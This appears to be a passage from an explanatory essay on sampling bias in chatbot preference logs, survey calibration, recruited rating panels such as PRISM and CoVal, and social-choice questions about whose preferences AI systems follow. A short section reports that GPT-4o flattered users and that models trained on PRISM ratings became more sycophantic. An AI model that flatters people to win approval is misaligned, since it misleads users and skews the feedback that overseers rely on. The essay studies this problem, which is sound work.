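Even a tiny correlation between people's answers and whether they respond can cause a large error. Meng considers voting intentions reported by 1% of eligible American voters in 2016, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, he estimated that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to a pollster was about −0.005. The size of the error is then 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of about 400 people. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because people become more confident in a wrong answer as they collect more data.

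The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. If ChatGPT's billion users differed from other adults by six percentage points on a yes-or-no preference that splits adults worldwide about evenly, the average over all those users would estimate the worldwide split no more accurately than a random sample of 100 adults.

Weighting changes two terms in the formula. The correlation depends on each recorded person's weight, and good weights bring it closer to zero. But the middle term becomes √((1 − f + CV²) / f), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so unequal weights make it larger. Meng accepts that weighting often reduces the error, but he doubts that it can make a self-selected sample of a large population as good as a random one, because the remaining correlation would have to be almost exactly zero.

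Nobody can check this from the log alone. Everyone in a log has an R of 1, and ρ can't be estimated when R doesn't vary, so an analyst needs an outside source that gives the true average.

### Surveys of 250,000 people a week

Such a source existed for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted first doses from state and local records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys of American adults from January to May 2021.

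| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 a wave | About 1,000 a wave |
| How people joined | Invitation on Facebook | Text message or email | Panel recruited by post from random addresses |
| Share of invited people who answered | 1% | 6–8% | 50% of panel members |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race | Age, gender, race, education, income, party |
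| Overestimate in mid-May | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey's effective sample size for estimating the vaccination rate was below 10 in April. Part of its error came from weighting on too few variables. People with no education beyond high school were 39% of adults but 21% of the weighted Facebook sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated.

The Household Pulse is a harder case for defenders of weighting, because its estimate was off by more than ten points even after weighting on education and race. Its weights were also so unequal that they more than doubled the middle term in Meng's formula. Weighting could therefore reduce the error only by cutting the correlation by more than half.

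Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did, to separate the effects of recruitment from those of weighting. The result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the difference therefore came from who answered, although the questions also differed in wording. Small surveys aren't automatically better, though. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the team checked also missed the official figure.

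### What a biased sample can still do

Defenders of weighting can point out that an estimate with a smaller error is better, even if it is still wrong. In the hundred-user example, the plain average over events is 69.4%, which is 38.4 points above the true 31%. Weighting reduces the error to 7.3 points, removing about four fifths of it.

Whether the remaining error matters depends on the question. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, defended it in reply to an early version of the vaccine paper. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect local changes and compare places. If every state's figure is too high by a similar amount, the ranking of states is still correct. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank states as accurately as the survey did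 on 27 March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. The effective sample size of 10 therefore applies only to the national average. They also objected that Meng's correlation includes other kinds of error, such as people misreporting whether they are vaccinated.

Estimates of change over time are less reliable. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level.

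A chatbot company's ranking of possible answers will hold for the public if non-users like each answer less than users do by about the same amount. The ranking fails if non-users would order the answers differently, and the company can't tell from its log whether they would. Trends are also doubtful when the user base changes as fast as ChatGPT's did in its first three years.

### Calibrating a log with a random survey

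A small random survey can supply the missing part. Suppose a company shows pairs of answers to 1,000 randomly chosen members of the public, asks which they prefer, and asks whether they ever use the chatbot. About 400 of them never do, and about 20% of those 400 prefer the long answer. The company then computes

(share of users in the survey × weighted log average) + (share of non-users in the survey × non-users' average)

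The result is 31%, with a standard error of about 0.85 points. The survey alone would also give 31% on average, but with a standard error of about 1.5 points, and it would need nearly 3,000 people to be as precise as the combination. The log helps because it gives an almost exact figure for the 60% of the public who use the chatbot, so the survey is needed only to estimate the figure for the other 40%.

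The 600 users in the survey provide a check. If 38% of them prefer the long answer, the log and the survey are probably measuring the same thing. If 50% do, people choose differently when a researcher asks them, and the company shouldn't combine the two figures. With 600 users, the check would usually detect a difference of six points or more.

Pooling the two sources by size would waste the survey, because a log of a million users would get 99.9% of the weight. Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. In this example, the log is as informative as a random sample of about 40 people, and the survey is as informative as one of 1,000, so the best average of their overall figures gives the log a weight of only 4%.

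Another method weights the sample to match a known figure. From June 2021, the AP-NORC panel weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the official vaccination count. A chatbot company could reduce the weight of logged users who like long answers until they make up 31% of the weighted total, as in the survey, and then estimate other preferences, such as how much people like flattery. This assumes that a taste for flattery is related to a taste for long answers in the same way among users and non-users. The weighted figure for long answers will match the survey because the weights were chosen to make it match, so the match isn't evidence that the estimate for flattery is right.

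All this depends on the survey being close to random, and many people refuse to answer surveys. Meng notes that small surveys have some protection, because their margins of error are wide enough to cover a modest bias. If refusals shifted the result of the survey of 1,000 by two points, its 95% interval would still contain the true value about 74% of the time. With the same bias, the interval from a log of a million people would almost never contain it.

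### Recruiting people to judge answers

Someone who has never used a chatbot may have no opinion about how long its answers should be. Researchers can solve this by recruiting people and letting them try the models during the study. Recruiting also means that whether people supply data about a product no longer depends on whether they like it.

The best-known public collection of this kind is PRISM, which Sana and colleagues used to train models on weighted preferences. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). About one in six had never knowingly used a language model. Participants described how they wanted an AI to behave, then had up to six conversations with language models, some about their values or a controversial subject. They rated the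 answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without knowing which of 21 models had written them. The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

No model satisfied a majority, and in the American sample even the most popular one had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four on offer. Rankings also depended on who took part. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and an early Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia.

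Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, the average American was less satisfied than when 100 people from the census-matched sample chose. When 100 white Americans chose, the population as a whole was slightly more satisfied, even though non-white participants were less satisfied.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar test of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism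 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the prompts and because, as it acknowledges, the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the Spec. OpenAI adopted some changes based on participants' answers and rejected or postponed others.

In the same study, participants rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts, in *CoVal*. For example, one criterion for a question about universal basic income was that the model should present arguments on both sides.

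In a follow-up study, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, and newcomers did so about as often as returning participants. This is modest evidence that one group's criteria carry over to another. But an average of only about 17 people considered each prompt, too few to compare age groups or countries on individual prompts. Hitzig and colleagues also don't claim that CoVal perfectly represents what all people want.

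### Stated answers and logged behaviour

People's stated preferences often disagree with their behaviour. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, in September 2025. Each person talked to four unnamed models side by side, then ranked them, rated them and said how much they would pay for each. The team also recorded behaviour that a product might log: which model each person replied to first and how much they wrote to each.

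Participants' ratings and willingness to pay indicated the same favourite model 72% of the time. Stated preferences matched behaviour only about 30% to 39% of the time, and with four models, they would match about 25% of the time by chance. Behaviour in a real product may be more informative, because these participants were told to talk to every model. Still, someone may write more to a model because it misunderstood them, and researchers can't tell that apart from enthusiasm using a log alone.

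Asking people for ratings doesn't remove the flattery problem that OpenAI had with GPT-4o. PRISM-X found that models trained on the original PRISM ratings became more sycophantic. Among conversations of the same length, participants also rated the more sycophantic ones higher. A thumbs-up and a study rating both record a person's reaction within minutes. A log at least covers the tasks people really brought, and it can show whether they came back the following month. A recruited participant often has no task that matters to them and no reason to return except the fee.

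People's stated preferences seem fairly stable. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. When they wrote it, 19.4% of them had never used a language model. Even if everyone who didn't agree belonged to that group, 59% of the group still stood by what they had written before using one. That is some reason to take non-users' stated wishes seriously, although people can easily endorse a general request for accuracy or politeness.

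Recruited panels are also skewed. PRISM's participants were English speakers who do paid tasks online, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. OpenAI's participants had to read English. Panels also lose their non-users over time. By September 2025, only 2.1% of the PRISM-X participants (about 11 people) had never used a language model, while roughly half of American adults don't use chatbots.

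A study of the public's preferences could instead recruit the way Ipsos does, by mailing invitations to random addresses and lending tablets to people without internet access. Few such people take part, but they affect the result. In one Axios-Ipsos wave of about 1,000 people, leaving out the 21 who had been offline raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point, which moved it further from the official figure.

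## Whose preferences a system should follow

A company can use a random survey to correct a log's average for the people missing from it. Whether it should depends on whose preferences it wants its system to follow, and the company can't use statistics to decide that. In the invented town of a thousand, 44% of the hundred chatbot users prefer long answers, compared with 31.4% of all residents, and each figure is correct for the population it describes.

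### From current users to all of humanity

Suppose that 300 of the town's 900 non-users would use the chatbot if it cost less or worked better in their language. Of these potential users, 40% prefer long answers, compared with 25% of the other 600 non-users. Suppose also that the company must decide whether to let the chatbot write letters to the town council that falsely appear to come from many different residents. Among users, 60% favor allowing this, compared with 55% of potential users and 35% of everyone else.

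| Target population | People | Prefer long answers | Would allow the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | 100 | 44% | 60% |
| Current and potential users | 400 | 41% | 56% |
| All residents | 1,000 | 31.4% | 43.5% |

Most people in every row prefer short answers, so the company can choose a default length without deciding whose preferences to follow. A majority of current and potential users support the letters, but a majority of residents do not, so the decision about the letters depends on which population the company follows.

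Potential users are hard to identify because who they are depends on the company's plans. A lower price would attract different people than better performance in Hindi would.

Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, often start from a broader group. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, assume a "stakeholder population" of everyone an AI system will affect. They add that small children and animals might need others to represent them. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, count users, non-users, content producers and the platform itself as stakeholders. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, include the public but leave out the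 company that controls the system, since it makes the final decisions anyway.

When a government adopts a system for its schools or tax office, it is natural for the system to follow the preferences of that country's citizens. OpenAI reports that governments want "sovereign AI" that goes beyond translation, and it is piloting a version of ChatGPT that uses local curricula for students in Estonia.

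The largest group whose preferences a system could follow is humanity. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the American talk-show host Tucker Carlson in September 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the collective moral view of its user base, then that it should reflect a weighted average of humanity's. He reconciled the two by naming the user base "for now" and humanity "eventually". He didn't say what the weights should be. If every person counted equally, about a fifth of the weight would go to people in countries where OpenAI doesn't operate.

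### The case for users

Users bear the direct results of most of what a chatbot does, so decisions such as how long its answers are should follow users' preferences. Someone who gets three pages when they wanted one sentence loses time, but a neighbour who has never opened the chatbot is unaffected. Suppose that 60% of the town's 100 users preferred long answers, but only 30% of its 900 non-users did. The average over all residents would be 33%, so a system that followed it would give short answers by default. That default would disappoint 60 users without benefiting any non-users.

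Another reason to follow users' preferences is that users chose the product and can leave it. Altman told Carlson that he likes to treat adult users like adults, giving them a lot of freedom within broad limits. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. The argument from choice is weaker when someone else chose the product, since students and employees can't easily leave a chatbot that their school or firm adopted.

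### The case for a wider public

Following users' preferences is easy to justify for answer length, which affects almost nobody else, but harder for contested moral questions. Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether it is wrong for his daughter to marry a woman. The daughter may never have used a chatbot, but the reply could change how her father treats her, so she may have more at stake than he does.

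Carlson asked Altman whether he would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage as strongly as Carlson said most Africans do. Altman replied that users should be free to hold that view and that the AI shouldn't call them immoral, though it might suggest another way to think about the question. That answer protects the father's freedom but leaves open how much the daughter's interests should count. Altman also said he worries more about small changes in the model's behaviour than about getting the big moral decisions wrong, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it every day.

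People missing from a log may still want the product. Price, language or lack of service may have kept them away. A bus company that surveys only its passengers won't hear from people who don't ride because no bus stops near them. Similarly, a chatbot company that follows only its users' preferences will miss those of people who want to use the chatbot but can't.

Whose preferences a system should follow also depends partly on what the company claims. In the report on its survey of about 1,000 people, OpenAI refers to "all of humanity" and "all the people we serve" in the same sentence. If a company claims to align a model with human values, an average over its users can't support that claim, because the claim also covers people who don't use the model. The company could consult more people or claim less, so this argument doesn't apply to a company that promises only to serve its users.

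Including everyone affected causes a problem if disapproval is enough to make someone an affected party. Many people have opinions about what strangers should read, and anyone who disapproved of the father's private conversation would have a say in it. One option is to count harms to non-users, such as a council misled by fake letters, and ignore their tastes about other people's conversations. People will still disagree about what counts as a harm. Some opponents of same-sex marriage, for example, would say that a chatbot that defends it harms their community.

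### Recommendations, defaults and rules

A film recommendation mostly affects the person who receives it, so the target population is usually that one person. Following even one person's wishes can be difficult, though. Stray and colleagues ask what a recommender should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder and research indicates that the dieting videos the user wants would be harmful to them.

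A shared default applies to everyone who doesn't change it. Stray and colleagues note that no more than a few percent of users ever use most recommender controls. If chatbot settings are similar, the preferences that matter most in choosing a default are those of the large majority who will keep it, including newcomers. People who have already chosen their own settings need little say in it. Heavy users probably adjust their settings more often than light users do, which would be another reason not to let them dominate the default.

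Rules that bind all users need to reflect the preferences of non-users too. Altman's example was a ban on helping people build biological weapons. He accepted that a biologist might ask for harmless reasons, but said that society's interest conflicts with user freedom here. Many potential victims don't use ChatGPT, so averaging users' preferences would leave out people the rule protects. Such a rule may also rest on something other than preferences. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) introduces its "red-line principles" by calling human safety and human rights paramount, and people usually think rights hold regardless of what the majority wants.

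When OpenAI compared its participants' views with the Model Spec, it said that it would be less likely to adopt a change the higher the affected instruction stood in the Spec's hierarchy, especially at the platform level. Public input therefore currently has the least influence on platform-level rules, where the case for including non-users is strongest. OpenAI has a reason for caution, because participants judged single prompts without necessarily considering wider effects such as mass political persuasion. For example, a person could reasonably approve of a system writing one persuasive letter but oppose it writing a million.

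### What personalization can settle

If a chatbot can adapt to each user, 44 of the town's users can get long answers and 56 can get short ones, which mostly settles the dispute over the default. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe methods for adapting to each user without a separate model for each person. In one approach, all users share a set of reward components, each of which scores answers differently. The developer uses a handful of a user's choices to estimate how much each component should count for that user.

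Personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, so some researchers want to limit it. Any such limit would be a rule that all users share. Personalization also doesn't help people affected by someone else's use of a system. For example, council members who receive fake letters written with a chatbot aren't helped by being able to adjust their own chatbots.

Groups could have separate systems instead. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who can't agree on a restaurant and go to different ones. A developer could divide people in advance, for instance by country, or collect feedback first and group people who agree.

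Altman described something like the first option when Carlson asked about assisted dying. He could imagine ChatGPT explaining the local law and the available choices to a terminally ill adult in a country that permits it, though he said he was thinking on the spot. But a country's citizens disagree too, so a national version still needs a way to choose between their views. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals could conflict.

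### Who votes and how the votes combine

Asking everyone affected is rarely possible. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative group, letting people elect representatives, or letting them delegate their say to someone they trust. Bachmann and colleagues would also allow regulators and advocacy organizations to speak for the public on technical questions.

The rule for combining preferences can matter as much as the choice of voters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

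- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, and B comes first.

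Chatbot developers often use something close to the Borda count without deliberately choosing it. Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions, the standard way to train a reward model on comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. If the comparisons come from an interaction log and training weights each event equally, the score is based on a random event instead of a random person, so a user with fifty comparisons counts fifty times as much as a user with one.

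The Borda count favours answers that few people strongly dislike. Suppose that when the father asks about his daughter's marriage, 45 of 100 people want the chatbot to defend same-sex marriage, 40 want the chatbot to criticize it, and 15 want both views set out. If setting out both views is everyone else's second choice, it gets 115 points and wins, although a vote on first choices would put it last. Supporters consider such results a fair compromise, while critics complain that the method rewards blandness.

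Conitzer and colleagues propose a method that makes explicit both whose preferences count and how they are combined. A developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, applies it to a simulated sample that matches the stakeholder population, and combines the predicted ratings by a stated rule. The same model could serve several target populations, with a different simulated sample for each. Like post-stratification, the method assumes that non-users would rate answers the way users with the same characteristics do.

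### Equal weight and unequal stakes

Bachmann and colleagues doubt that giving each person one vote suits AI, because a system may affect some people much more than others. Social choice theorists call this seemingly neutral requirement anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if any two people swap ballots. Bachmann and colleagues also point out that a system that ignores everyone satisfies anonymity perfectly.

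Suppose a rule about how the town's chatbot discusses same-sex marriage would give 950 residents one unit of wellbeing each and take 20 units from each of 50 gay residents. If each resident has one vote, the rule passes by 950 to 50, although the total loss of 1,000 units exceeds the total gain of 950. Equal votes match people's interests only when everyone has about the same amount at stake. Counting interactions instead wouldn't correct this, because how much someone uses the chatbot is at best a sign of their own stake and shows nothing about the stakes of non-users such as the daughter.

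Ordinary preference data may not reveal how strongly people feel. If each person compares only one pair of answers, the data looks the same for a population that doesn't care as for one split evenly between two passionate camps. Halpern and colleagues cite research finding that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate the strength of their preference.

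A developer who knew everyone's stakes exactly would still have to choose how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues imagine one answer that gives everybody a benefit of 2 and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Adding the benefits produces a tie, but multiplying them, as Nash welfare does, favours the first answer, since for two people 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Weighting by stake also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three evaluators would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to their honest rating of 3. The median is 6 either way, so using it removes the incentive. But a median would disregard how much the 50 gay residents stand to lose.

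Bachmann and colleagues argue that people should set the weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Somebody would still have to decide who sits on that council and how to weight its members' votes. Equal votes are a reasonable choice, because nobody has to measure stakes and nobody gains by exaggerating theirs in a yes-or-no vote. A community that uses equal votes can still protect a badly affected minority by guaranteeing some rights that no vote can override.

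Stray and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was no widely agreed process for resolving such trade-offs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests consulting affected populations periodically, for example by voting, because both AI capabilities and public attitudes change. Regular votes would also let people revise whose preferences are given weight, and how much.
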